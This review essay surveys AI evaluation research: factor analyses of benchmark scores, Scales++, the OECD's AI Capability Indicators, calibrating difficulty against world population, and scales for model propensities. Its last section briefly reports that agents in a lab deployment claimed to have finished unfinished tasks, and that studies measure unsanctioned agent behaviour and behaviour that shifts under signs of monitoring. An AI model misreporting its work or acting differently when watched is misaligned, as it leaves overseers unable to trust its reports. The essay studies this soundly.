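The main rival approach, factor analysis, analyzes the models' scores without using information about what the questions require. It identifies hidden abilities, called factors, and calculates how much of the variation in scores each one explains. Such analyses usually find one to three factors.

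Burnell and others, including Hernández-Orallo, published a factor analysis in 2023. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), it covered 29 models from the HELM benchmark suite. Its three factors were reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, and comprehension correlated with both reasoning (0.51) and language modelling (0.43). The same paper describes an analysis of the Open LLM Leaderboard in which a single general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor that explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

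Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used a closely related method, principal component analysis, in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The largest component captured about half the variance in benchmark scores. A second, of borderline statistical significance, was high for models that were good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers on it were all Anthropic's Claude models, hence the title. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that benchmarks from different categories correlate almost as closely (a median of 0.68) as benchmarks from the same category (0.79).

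Results like these support using a single-number measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index places models on one scale and fits a curve for each benchmark that converts a model's index into an expected score. This is convenient for tracking progress over several years, as individual benchmarks become too easy. But the index predicts an average score, not which questions a model will get wrong.

The ADeLe Team replies that the factors depend on which models are sampled, and notes that two early studies found different numbers of factors, first three and then one. It also objects that Epoch AI used mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks, and argues that a model with only one to three abilities could hardly have the uneven strengths that users see.

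The number of factors found in benchmark scores may differ from the number of abilities behind them. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that in psychology "general intelligence" describes correlations between abilities, not how many there are. Epoch AI similarly says of its own result that benchmark scores would look much the same whether a single underlying ability drove them all or developers were working separately on many unrelated abilities and improving them all at once. It takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the second explanation.

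The reply is less convincing as a claim about instability. The number of factors has varied, but one large factor or component accounted for between half and three quarters of the variance in three analyses with different models and benchmarks. The early studies also used different benchmarks, so the change from three factors to one may not be due to the models. Uneven strengths are also compatible with a dominant factor, because a factor that explains 75% of the variance leaves 25% unexplained.

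The strongest argument for the scales is that they can describe a new question before any model has attempted it, which factor analysis can't do. Having many dimensions improves prediction moderately, according to the group's own figures. Going from one difficulty rating to the full set raised the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.84 on familiar tasks, but only from 0.70 to 0.75 on unseen benchmarks.

### Scales++

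Researchers at Thomson Reuters, Oxford and Imperial College London have put that practical advantage to use. Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Scales++*, wanted to estimate a model's score on a whole benchmark by running it on a few well-chosen questions. Earlier methods choose the questions by looking at which ones other models got right, so they need results from many models first and can't handle a brand-new benchmark. Scales++ chooses them by their demands:

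1. GPT-4o rates every question on 16 of the general scales.
2. A program groups questions with similar ratings and picks one from each group.
3. The new model answers only those questions, and each answer counts in proportion to the size of its group.
4. A second estimate uses the answers to fit a curve of success against demand for each scale, then predicts the unanswered questions.
5. The final estimate is a weighted average of the two.

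The estimates were off by 3.2 percentage points on average when they used 0.25% of the questions in the Open LLM Leaderboard, and by 2.9 points when they used 2% of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. Preparing a benchmark cost less than an eighteenth as much as it did with the earlier methods. Bean and colleagues also trained a small network to imitate GPT-4o's ratings, and it rated every question in the leaderboard in under 20 minutes.

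This is useful outside evidence that the ratings capture differences between questions that affect how models perform. It is weaker evidence about the accuracy of individual predictions, since errors on single questions can cancel out in an average. An error of 2.9 points also matters more on a hard test, since it is nearly a third of the score for a model that scores 10%.

### Human concepts applied to machines

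Even a reliable scale may not measure the trait it is named after. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025, revised May 2026) argues that treating a machine's score on a human test as strong evidence of a human-like trait is an "ontological error". Psychologists calibrate such tests on human populations, and a machine may reach the same answers by other means. The paper accepts that some traits of language models may overlap with human ones, but says that others may be entirely new.

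*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which a test is valid only if the attribute it measures exists and causes the scores. It says researchers can't assume that a human attribute exists in a statistical model. It also warns of the "jingle fallacy", which is treating two things as the same because they share a name. The paper's examples are traits such as anxiety and conscientiousness, which are harder to attribute to a machine than an ability to solve logic problems.

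The Cambridge group had accepted part of this criticism before anyone applied it to the general scales. In *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023), Wang and colleagues warned against giving human tests to machines without first examining the tests, and argued that psychological constructs are worth borrowing because they can predict behaviour on new tasks. Zhou and colleagues reason similarly in the general-scales preprint, observing that everyday words such as "smart" and "shy" developed because they help people explain and predict one another's behaviour. They kept concepts that seem equally informative about machines, such as reasoning and comprehension, and consider working memory and processing speed much less informative.

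This addresses the objection to human norms fairly well, since a model's ability score depends on the demands of the questions and not on how the model compares with a human population. It only partly addresses the objection about names. One question in the supplement asks for the best osteopathic treatment for a cancer patient's back pain. The human raters and GPT-4o both rated it level 5 for applied-science knowledge, yet GPT-4o answered it correctly. Zhou and colleagues suggest that either both ratings were wrong or something outside the scales affected the result. GPT-4o may have guessed correctly from the ten options. Specialist knowledge that is rare among people may also be common in a model's training text, which would make the question fairly easy for a model even though it is hard for a person.

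## Comparing AI with human skill levels, 2021 to 2026

The general scales measure how demanding a question a model can answer, but not how many people could also answer it. A government planning its schools needs to know how AI compares with people. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, has been working on such a comparison since 2019, with some help from Cambridge and Valencia.

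### From human tests to the OECD's own scales

Economists had already forecast how many jobs machines could take over, but with little information about the machines. In Frey and Osborne's influential forecast, AI researchers judged whether computers could do 70 occupations, and a statistical model extended their judgements to about 700. The researchers worked from one-line descriptions of each occupation's tasks. Révai, Staneva and Baret of the OECD point out that such descriptions give little idea of how difficult the tasks are. The OECD's education research centre launched the AI and the Future of Skills project to study the machines first. It wanted to know which human capabilities AI and robots would be unable to reproduce over the next few decades, and what education would help people develop them.

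The OECD's pilot study, *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand* (2017), had already used a test designed for people, the Survey of Adult Skills, which covers literacy, numeracy and problem solving with computers. The foreword to the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* (2021) reports that AI already outperformed most adults on basic information processing. However, the pilot compared people's actual results with experts' opinions of what AI could do.

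The project ran more expert assessments, then built its own scales. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains that in many areas no test gives comparable results for people and machines. Rating AI on work tasks was no easier, because the economy contains many thousands of them and most require several skills at once. The OECD therefore chose nine broad capabilities and had experts describe five levels of each.

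### What Cambridge and Valencia contributed

Hernández-Orallo's *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter in the 2021 volume, lists 14 abilities that apply to both people and machines. He wrote it under his Valencian affiliation, and had drawn up the list with Karina Vold in 2019. The abilities are:

- memory, attention and search, planning, and navigation
- visual processing, auditory processing, and physical interaction with objects
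- comprehension and expression, communication, emotion and self-control, and modelling other minds
- learning and abstraction, quantitative and logical reasoning, and metacognition (judging one's own knowledge and chances of success)

Hernández-Orallo and Vold merged lists of abilities from human psychology, animal cognition and AI. They kept two abilities separate if a system could conceivably master one and fail at the other. A list based only on people could combine abilities that happen to go together in humans. This taxonomy later became the basis for the rubrics for the general scales.

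The chapter also argues against giving human tests to machines. A person who passes one reasoning test can usually do many related things, but developers can build a program just for that test. Hernández-Orallo reports that whenever researchers had access to a type of IQ problem, they soon built systems that excelled at it and could do nothing else. Claims that "AI" can do both A and B often combine results from two different systems.

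He still preferred a scale that does not depend on who takes the test. He argued that if evaluators had to compare scores with people's, they should use the whole distribution of human results, because the average is a misleading threshold for "human level". Even percentiles would not fully solve the problem, since they depend on how much people vary on each test.

The other Cambridge chapter is *Common sense skills*, by Crosby, Halina and Cheke (2021), all then at the Leverhulme Centre. It examines the everyday abilities a machine would need in a workplace, such as remembering where things are, understanding cause and effect, and interpreting a colleague's ambiguous behaviour. Cheke and Hernández-Orallo were also two of the volume's five "Critical Friends", who advised the project as it developed. The OECD thanks Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed, Schellaert and Vold among the dozens of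 experts who took part in or advised on later assessments.

Cambridge researchers had a limited role in the OECD scales published in 2025. The OECD credits 32 experts with writing the technical chapters and another 25 with reviewing them. Hernández-Orallo and Kexin-Jiang Chen wrote one of the nine scales, on metacognition and critical thinking. Cheke and Marko Tešić, a co-author of the workplace profiles published in 2026, were among the OECD's reviewers and advisers. Other people led the work on the remaining scales, including Kenneth Forbus and Patrick Kyllonen, who wrote the one for problem solving.

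### The AI Capability Indicators

The OECD released the scales in June 2025 as its AI Capability Indicators, in a beta version. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 covers every aspect of the corresponding human ability. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives these ratings for the most advanced systems of November 2024:

| Domain | Level in 2024 | Systems behind the rating | Main obstacle to the next level |
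| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 3 | GPT-4o and similar models | weak reasoning, invented facts |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's robot dog AIBO | limited social perception in GPT-4o, basic problem solving in AIBO |
| Problem solving | 2 | logic-based planning programs | problems described in everyday language |
| Creativity | 3 | the game-playing program AlphaZero | adapting its output to a changing field |
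| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | the best language models | unfamiliar information, judging their own knowledge |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | language models | learning through interaction with the world |
| Vision | 3 | specialised vision systems | large changes in lighting and objects |
| Manipulation | 2 | factory robot arms | clutter and movement |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | delivery and industrial robots | multi-step tasks, reliable work with people |

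Experts assigned the ratings using whatever evidence was available. For vision, they sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600. About half performed at level 2, three reached level 4 and none reached level 5. For knowledge, learning and memory, they analysed how systems were designed. For creativity, which had no comprehensive benchmark, they relied on examples.

The rule for awarding a level isn't entirely clear. The OECD's overview requires a system to have most aspects of a level "consistently and reliably", whereas the methods chapter says AI at a given level can simulate all of them. Language models got level 3 for language under the looser rule, despite weak reasoning and an inability to learn as they went along.

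No single system had all nine ratings. Language models on their own were at level 2 for creativity, and the OECD's *From PISA to AI* places them at level 1 for problem solving. The table therefore combines the best results of language models, a game-playing program, planning software and robots, a practice Hernández-Orallo had warned about in 2021. It may still be useful for judging what technology as a whole can do, but an employer who buys one system will not get every ability at the level shown.

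The levels also do not measure how far AI is from an average person. The planning programs at level 2 already outperformed people at narrow jobs such as logistics planning. The OECD put what AI could already do at the bottom of each scale and what it could not yet do at the top, and it acknowledges that this is why every rating was 2 or 3. Its conclusion that AI was "still well behind humans across all scales" partly reflects that choice. The same level can mean different things on different scales. On the scale for knowledge, learning and memory, systems stop hallucinating, or inventing facts, at level 5, but on the metacognition scale they critically evaluate their own knowledge at level 3.

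### The metacognition scale, level by level

Hernández-Orallo and Chen's scale covers three things: monitoring one's own thinking, knowing what one knows, and identifying the information a task requires. The general scales have a separate rubric for each. Most of the OECD scales describe what an AI system can do, but this one describes what a task demands, in keeping with the Cambridge approach. The OECD gives an example for each level:

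| Level | What the task demands | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Recognising simple limits in a familiar subject | A robot cooking soup for lactose-intolerant guests must work out whether it can replace the cream, and say how long the job will take |
| 2 | Noticing gaps and making measured guesses | An assistant does the weekly shopping on a budget, replaces missing products and asks the customer only when in doubt |
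| 3 | Combining familiar and unfamiliar ideas | A robot meets a kind of door handle it has never seen and must look up how it works or experiment |
| 4 | Regulating one's thinking when the problem is ambiguous and information may be missing | An assistant doing paperwork must decide whether it has every attachment or needs to ask someone |
| 5 | Balancing goals, resources and skills, including when to delegate or give up | An assistant must find a file whose name refers to an eclipse "or similar" and email it to Jason |

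In the level 5 example, the assistant has to decide how closely a file name must match, when to conclude the file does not exist, and whether it can use the email system. A careless assistant might send the wrong file and report success. But this is now an ordinary job for an AI agent, and it seems easier than the description of level 5 suggests. One success would not show that an agent could also decide when to abandon a long project.

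Hernández-Orallo and Chen tried the scale on questions from three existing benchmarks. One tests whether a model can tell which information it needs to answer a question, another tests whether it can tell if a fact is knowable at all, and the third tests how well it handles conflicting evidence. They estimated how demanding each question was and compared this with how language models performed. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, generally scored between levels 2 and 3, and the OECD's summary table gives level 2.

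### Whether the OECD has updated the ratings

The ratings are now two years old. They take into account an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1, but not o3 or DeepSeek-R1, which the OECD left to the next edition. It promised an update for early 2026. Keeping the indicators up to date was also one of two priorities for 2026 in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* project, according to Futurium, a European Commission website. By June 2026, however, the project's page showed neither a full version nor new ratings.

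The AI Exposure Measure of May 2026, a new application of the scales, compares the level of AI in each of the nine domains with the level an occupation requires and combines the gaps into an index. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that office and administrative support had the smallest total gap, followed by production, food preparation and serving, and sales.

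Adding up a job's gaps can hide a single missing ability that may be enough to prevent automation. A job that requires manipulation three levels beyond what robots can do might have the same total as a job with gaps of one level in three domains. If the measure still uses the 2024 ratings, it will underestimate how close newer models are to being able to do jobs that depend on language and reasoning. The OECD says that effects on jobs will also depend on adoption, regulation and social choices.

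### Whose performance counts as human level

The OECD acknowledges that some of its scales compare AI with an average person and others with an expert, a choice that can reverse a conclusion. One PISA question gives a formula for walking, n/P = 140, where n is steps per minute and P is the length of a pace in metres. Students must work out the speed of a man whose pace is 0.80 metres. He takes 112 steps a minute, so he walks 89.6 metres a minute, or about 5.4 kilometres an hour. Only 19% of students in the PISA sample got this right. A program that could solve such problems would be well above the average 15-year-old in the sample but unremarkable by an engineer's standards.

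It is also unclear which tools people should have when they are compared with AI. In 2021 Hernández-Orallo argued that tests should let people use the AI tools they normally work with, since almost nobody writes without a spellchecker or the internet. This would measure what people can do at work, but the human standard would rise whenever the tools improved, making it a poor baseline for tracking AI over several years.

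Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose the whole world population as the reference. The team comes mostly from Valencia and Cambridge and includes Hernández-Orallo. They took the 18 general scales and tried to find out how rare success is among people at each level. Their formula is

L = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of the world's population that would answer a question correctly, L is the question's level, and B is the base, which sets how quickly success becomes rarer as L rises. Another version in the paper adds half a level to every question, which does not affect the bases. The original rule of thumb corresponds to B = 10, so a question that 10% of people can answer is at level 1 and one that 1% can answer is at level 2.

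The base makes an enormous difference at the higher levels. In a world of eight billion people, the formula gives these numbers who could answer a question, using the original base and two that Romero and colleagues estimated:

| Level | Original rule, B = 10 | Knowledge, B ≈ 5.1 | Volume, B ≈ 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 800 million | 1.6 billion | 250 million |
| 2 | 80 million | 308 million | 7.8 million |
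| 3 | 8 million | 60 million | 244,000 |
| 4 | 800,000 | 12 million | 7,600 |
| 5 | 80,000 | 2.3 million | 240 |

If these bases are right, a model at level 5 for knowledge would match millions of people, while one at level 5 for volume (how long a task takes) would match a few hundred. Multiplying a level by log₁₀(B) converts it to the original base-10 scale, where these two levels become 3.5 and 7.5. Romero and colleagues consider the knowledge scale well calibrated, but its estimated base gives 29 times as many people at level 5 as the original rule does.

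### How the calibration works, and its errors

Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues used five sources with published results for individual questions:

- PISA, with 64 questions on mathematics, reading and science
- TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science for children aged about 9 to 14
- ICAR, a public collection of reasoning tests, from which they took 25 questions
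- UK Biobank, a health study in which 168,415 adults attempted 13 reasoning questions in two minutes
- 401 questions from the 2024 Nature study of reliability, answered by 189 people in the United States and Britain

The researchers gave a language model each question, its success rate and a description of the people who had taken the test. They then asked it to estimate what percentage of the world's population would succeed, taking into account age, schooling, forgetting, health and language. To find the base for a scale, they kept the questions rated at least as high on that scale as on any other, averaged the estimated difficulty at each level and fitted a straight line to the averages.

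To check the method, the researchers gave five language models the success rate of one group, such as women or younger people, and asked for the rate among all test-takers. On ICAR, the estimates had an average error of 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for the group's unadjusted rate, so the adjustment helped. On TIMSS, the error was 12 to 16 points, and the correlation between the estimates and the true rates was only about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the groups' unadjusted rates. The two correlations may combine the groups differently, but they provide no evidence that the adjustment helped on TIMSS.

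Even the ICAR error could matter on a logarithmic scale. Mistaking 46% for 50% changes a question's level by less than 0.04, but mistaking 1% for 5% changes it from 2 to 1.3. The upper levels depend on very small percentages, and school tests contain few, if any, questions that only one person in 10,000 can answer, so the numbers for levels 4 and 5 are largely extrapolation.

The check also doesn't test the most important step, extrapolating from test-takers to the world population. It only shows how well a language model can extrapolate from some test-takers to all of them. About three quarters of the people in the original ICAR sample lived in the United States, and most were students. Romero and colleagues warn that language models have Western biases and that errors on TIMSS grew with cultural distance. They also note that the world population includes babies and people with dementia,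 so AI can reach "human level" more easily than it could reach a standard based on healthy, educated adults.

The estimated bases varied widely. The base was about 17 for attention and 6.7 for metacognition, but near 1 for comprehension and expression and for spatial reasoning. A base of 1 would mean that people are as likely to succeed at level 5 as at level 1. Romero and colleagues conclude that the higher levels on these scales are easier than the rubrics assume. For spatial reasoning, the ratings or the questions themselves may be flawed, because AI models' success also did not fall as the rating rose. For modelling other minds, estimated difficulty fell as the level rose, probably because levels 3 and 4 had so few questions.

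The paper is more convincing as a test of the tenfold rule than as a finished scale of human skill. Better estimates would require giving the same questions, including very hard ones, to broad samples of people in many countries.

### The case against aiming at human level

Some of the same researchers think that human level is the wrong goal for AI. In August 2026 Hernández-Orallo, Cheke and five others published "The next Turing tests" in Science. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from Cambridge's Centre for Human-Inspired AI, they argue that Alan Turing's old test of whether a machine can pass for a person still shapes ideas about general intelligence and superintelligence. They propose judging AI from three standpoints:

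- Diversity: whether a system's strengths, weaknesses and behaviour suit a particular role.
- Partnership: whether working with the system empowers people, or makes them dependent and erodes their skills.
- Systemicity: whether using it benefits society as a whole, including people other than the user.

The argument for diversity is strong because a system can be useful without resembling a person. An assistant that answers patients' questions must interpret their questions correctly and refer them to a doctor when necessary, but its score in olympiad mathematics hardly matters. The OECD, by contrast, suggests level 5 on all nine scales as a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence. A system could be excellent for most jobs without coming close to that benchmark, and reaching it would not guarantee that a system suited every job.

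The calibration work still has a purpose. Romero and colleagues use human data to set the unit of measurement, much as the size of the Earth once defined the metre, and they do not treat the average person as a target. A school system deciding what to teach also has good reason to compare machines with its students.

Ability profiles can help with diversity, but they can't show whether a partnership works. To test that, researchers could follow people for a year as they use an AI assistant, then compare how well they work with and without it. The effects on society would be even harder to measure, since they may take years to appear and different groups may disagree about what counts as a benefit.

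The emphasis on lost skills is also a change for Hernández-Orallo. In 2021 he wrote that people's memory for facts was declining because they could look them up, and that this should count as empowering as long as the technology did not fail.

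## Measuring what a system tends to do, 2026

Two AI systems with the same ability profile can behave differently when a patient asks a question neither can answer. One may say it doesn't know, while the other makes up an answer. These systems differ in propensity, which is what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. In 2026, researchers in Valencia and Cambridge began to measure propensities on numerical scales, as they had done with abilities.

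Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, define capabilities and propensities by what makes behaviour change. A capability shows in how success varies as a task gets harder, and a propensity in how behaviour varies with incentives, such as whether the user seems malicious or whether there are signs of monitoring. Neither can substitute for the other. For example, a model may be able to describe how to make a dangerous chemical but never give that description under any conditions an evaluator may ethically test.

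They also argue that red-teaming doesn't measure propensities. Testers look for the few prompts that provoke bad behaviour, so their results don't show whether a system misbehaves routinely or only under contrived provocation. To measure the propensity, an evaluator would have to vary the incentive in steps and record how often the behaviour occurs at each step.

### A band in place of a threshold

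The ability curve only ever rises with ability, because being better at arithmetic never makes a sum harder. Caution is different. An investor with too little of it gambles the savings away, and one with too much keeps them under the mattress. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (February 2026), Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each question two bounds, L and U. Success is likely when the system's propensity, θ, lies between them:

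P = σ(a(θ − L)) × σ(a(U − θ))

Here σ is the logistic curve and a is the slope, as in item response theory. The first factor falls when θ is too low, and the second falls when θ is too high.

The plain product gives poor results for narrow bands. With a slope of 1 and a band from 0 to 1, even a system exactly in the middle would succeed only 39% of the time. The paper corrects this with a steeper slope and a divisor:

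P = σ(a′(θ − L)) × σ(a′(U − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

where r = (U − L)/2 and a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1

In the middle of the band, both factors equal σ(a′r), so P is exactly 1. At either bound, P is close to one half (between 50% and 57% when a = 1), which matches the meaning of difficulty on the ability curve.

As U goes to infinity, the second factor goes to 1. The half-width r also grows without limit, so a′ shrinks to a and the divisor goes to 1. The formula then reduces to σ(a(θ − L)), the ordinary ability curve with difficulty L, so an ability is a propensity that a system can't have too much of.

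Two questions about risk show how this works. On the scale, −3 is extreme risk-seeking, 0 is indifference to risk and +3 is extreme risk aversion. In the first question, the goal is to preserve a $10,000 emergency fund at the highest expected value, and the choices are a speculative asset, an insured account or cash under a mattress. The insured account is correct, and the band runs from −2 to +1. In the second, a researcher can have a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400, or a 75.2% chance of $515, which is worth about $387 on average. The $500 is correct, and the band runs from −1 to +3. With a slope of 1, the formula gives these chances of a correct choice:

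| Risk aversion θ | Emergency fund, −2 to +1 | Research funding, −1 to +3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −3 | 14% | 4% |
| −2 | 55% | 17% |
| −1 | 95% | 54% |
| 0 | 95% | 90% |
| +1 | 55% | 100% |
| +2 | 14% | 90% |
| +3 | 2% | 54% |

The last figure in the funding column misdescribes behaviour. An extremely cautious researcher would always take the guaranteed $500, so the question has no real upper bound. The band stops at +3 only because the scale ends there. Without the upper bound, the formula gives 98%. An analyst who takes the +3 literally would expect very cautious models to fail questions they pass, and would tend to place them too near the middle of the scale.

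### Moving models with prompts

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested the method on risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions beyond one's knowledge. They used about 350 multiple-choice questions for each. In one colour question, a car buyer should choose the yellow car because it uses the least fuel, but a model with a strong enough preference for red or blue would not pick it.

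The language model GPT-4.1 set the bands using a written rubric. Starting at 0, it worked down the scale one level at a time, assessing whether a decision-maker with that much bias would still probably choose the unbiased option. The last level with a "yes" became the lower bound, and GPT-4.1 found the upper bound in the same way. For each model, the analysts then chose the θ that made its pattern of right and wrong answers most probable, which requires no results from other models.

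They ran twelve models from six families, including GPT-4o, o1 and open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each answered the questions without special instructions and again under seven prompts that told it to be biased to a given degree, from −3 to +3. The table shows the measured propensity in four cases:

| Model and propensity | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | No prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
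| Gemma 3, risk aversion | −2.22 | −2.21 | −0.99 | 0.05 | 1.43 | 2.47 | 2.41 | −0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, introversion | −1.11 | −0.62 | −0.42 | −0.13 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 1.93 | −0.13 |
| Llama 3.2, ultracrepidarianism | −1.64 | −1.56 | −0.81 | −0.61 | −0.58 | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.57 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, risk aversion | −1.35 | 3.64 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.05 | 1.40 | 3.63 | 0.83 |

Gemma 3 followed the prompts closely, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct followed them less closely. Llama 3.2, the smallest model, scored below zero even when instructed to give overconfident answers. The paper says the model may have resisted the instruction or been unable to follow it, and the measurement can't distinguish between the two.

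Some estimates are plainly faulty. Qwen3-4B-Thinking came out as extremely risk-averse when the prompt told it to seek risk. One estimate for o1 was −13.68, with a standard error of 393. Estimates with small standard errors can also be poor. GPT-4o's unprompted risk aversion was estimated at −1.34 with a standard error of only 0.02, but the fitted curve explained none of the variation in its answers.

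The successes are also less impressive than they look, because the prompts and the rubric describe bias in nearly the same terms. At +2 for risk aversion, the prompt told the model to take the safe option unless the risky one had a massive advantage, such as more than twice the expected value. The rubric also defines +2 as giving up the safe option only for a very large gain, so a model that obeys the prompt will score near +2 almost by construction. The successes show that the arithmetic can recover a known bias, which is worth checking, but the scale might still miss biases that arise in other ways.

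### How much propensities add to prediction

The next experiment asked whether the ratings helped predict success on questions written for another purpose. It used 360 questions from two existing datasets, TimeQA and MentalQA, each with a passage of text. Half of the questions could not be answered from the passage, and the right response was to say so. Ten models answered under prompts for caution (−2), neutrality (0) or overreach (+2). Assessors then predicted each result from the 18 general-scale ratings of the question, with or without its propensity ratings. The average AUROC was:

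| Assessor's input | Caution | Neutral | Overreach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 ability ratings | 0.686 | 0.673 | 0.670 |
| Ability ratings and ultracrepidarianism | 0.703 | 0.689 | 0.689 |
| Ability ratings and all four propensities | 0.698 | 0.693 | 0.689 |

Adding ultracrepidarianism raised the average AUROC by a little under 0.02. AUROC rose in 18 of the 27 combinations of model and prompt that the paper lists individually, fell in eight and stayed the same in one. The other three propensities added nothing on average, as one would expect, since a liking for red, for example, has no bearing on whether a passage contains an answer.

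This test favoured propensity ratings, because the experimenters had chosen questions on which overreaching causes failure. They also tried six ordinary benchmarks, including law-school and college admissions questions. Propensity ratings made no significant difference when the assessor had trained on the same benchmarks (p = 0.38), but they helped significantly on benchmarks it had not seen.

The paper concludes that propensities estimated on one benchmark predict behaviour on held-out tasks. The assessor results support this only indirectly, because the inputs were ratings of the questions and did not include the model's estimated θ. A more direct test would put a model's θ, estimated from the synthetic questions, into the formula with the bands of a new benchmark and check how often the forecasts were right.

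The evidence that a question needs two bounds is better. A question that systems with any propensity can pass has the same midpoint, 0, as one that only a perfectly neutral system can pass. When the experimenters replaced each band with its midpoint, AUROC on the passage questions fell by 0.009 to 0.017, depending on the rounding and the number of propensities, and five of the six comparisons were statistically significant.

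### The battery of 28 propensities

Four propensities are too few for a profile, and nobody would choose an AI system by its taste in colours. In October 2026 Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, released rubrics for 28, with 8,376 questions. They took the propensities from research on people and sorted them into five clusters:

- survival: risk aversion and impatience for rewards
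- needs: intrinsic motivation and the needs for affiliation, achievement and power
- personality: the "Big Five" traits, such as conscientiousness and neuroticism
- influence: cooperativeness, competitiveness, altruism, narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy and ultracrepidarianism
- values: ten, including security, tradition, conformity and power

GPT-4o wrote the questions, many of them set in high-stakes work such as cybersecurity or financial advice. Each question has an option that serves the stated goal, one that expresses the bias, and a third that is wrong for an unrelated reason. GPT-4o wrote each question to separate two neighbouring levels. A question meant to separate +1 from +2, for example, has an intended band of −3 to +1.

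Every intended band therefore reaches one end of the scale. Unlike the emergency-fund question, no question in the battery penalises both too much and too little of a propensity. An evaluator can still locate a system on the scale by combining questions that test opposite sides, but each question alone works much like an ability question.

To check the questions, Romero and colleagues had a second model, GPT-5.1, use the rubric to judge each question's band without seeing the intended band. Its judgment matched the intended band exactly for 30.5% of the questions and was within one level at both ends for 83.2%. On average, the two bands shared 80% of their levels.

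A rater who ignored the questions could still score fairly high on the last two measures. The six possible bands occur equally often, so always answering "−2 to +2" would come within one level at both ends 67% of the time, and always answering "−3 to +3" would share 71% of the levels on average. GPT-5.1 did better than these baselines, but not by a wide margin. For exact matches, always giving the same band would score 17%.

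Agreement was lowest on questions meant to catch a mild bias, which are probably the ones where it matters most. These questions have bands that stop at 0, and GPT-5.1 reproduced the bands exactly only about 8% of the time, usually judging that a mildly biased system would still choose correctly. In the February study, 42 of the 48 unprompted measurements were within one level of zero. If that is typical, the battery's measurements are least certain in the range where most ordinary models lie.

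Agreement also varied by propensity, from 62.1% exact matches for cooperativeness to 6.2% for psychopathy. For universalism (concern for everyone's welfare), only 54.4% of answers came within one level.

The check shows that two OpenAI models read the same rubrics in roughly compatible ways. As with the general scales, agreement doesn't show that a question about psychopathy measures psychopathy, and the researchers say there is no ground truth for the bands. They did not estimate any AI system's propensities with the new battery, and they did not test whether its 28 propensities are distinct in machines, which is doubtful for pairs such as the need for power and the value placed on power.

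### From multiple-choice questions to agents

Voudouris and colleagues say an evaluator must specify which system a measurement describes, because changing a model's system prompt or safety filter makes it a different system with different dispositions. By that standard, most of the February results describe a model combined with a particular prompt. Developers mainly need to know about tendencies that nobody asked for, which training may have produced by accident. To test whether the scale detects such tendencies, an experimenter could train one into a model without mentioning it in any prompt.

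The questions also spell out the goal and the options, whereas a system at work may have to notice for itself that it faces a choice. Research on questionnaires gives reason for caution about inferring behaviour from answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found an average correlation of only 0.09 between models' descriptions of themselves and people's ratings of their behaviour. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), self-descriptions were also a poor guide to what 25 models recommended in concrete scenarios. The Valencia and Cambridge questions ask for a decision in a written scenario, which is better than asking a model to describe itself but still different from observing what it does.

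*PropensityBench* (2025) tests behaviour more directly by giving an agent tools that simulate dangerous capabilities and recording whether it uses them. Because the tools supply the ability, the result depends mainly on the agent's choice. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, measured how 12 features of the environment affected unsanctioned behaviour by 23 models in 11 test environments. Strategic features, the kind relevant to fears about misaligned systems, explained about as much of the behaviour as non-strategic ones. A single θ for each propensity would not show what triggered the behaviour.

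Neither the February study nor the October battery has been tried on the misbehaviour of deployed agents. The second paper lists agents, and the stability of propensities over a long conversation, as future work. Some of that misbehaviour may not fit a three-option question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a two-week laboratory deployment in which agents had email, persistent memory and control of a file system. Several agents reported finishing tasks that the state of the system showed were unfinished. To predict this behaviour from a propensity score, researchers would first have to decide which of the 28 propensities it belongs to. Ultracrepidarianism, conscientiousness and Machiavellianism are all plausible.

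*Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, a post by a member of the institute's team, proposes judging research on propensities by how accurately it predicts behaviour in environments it has not used. The Cambridge group already judges its ability scales in much the same way. For propensities, the closest result so far is the improvement on unseen benchmarks, where the models answered exam questions.

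## How dangerous-capability thresholds are judged, 2023 to 2026

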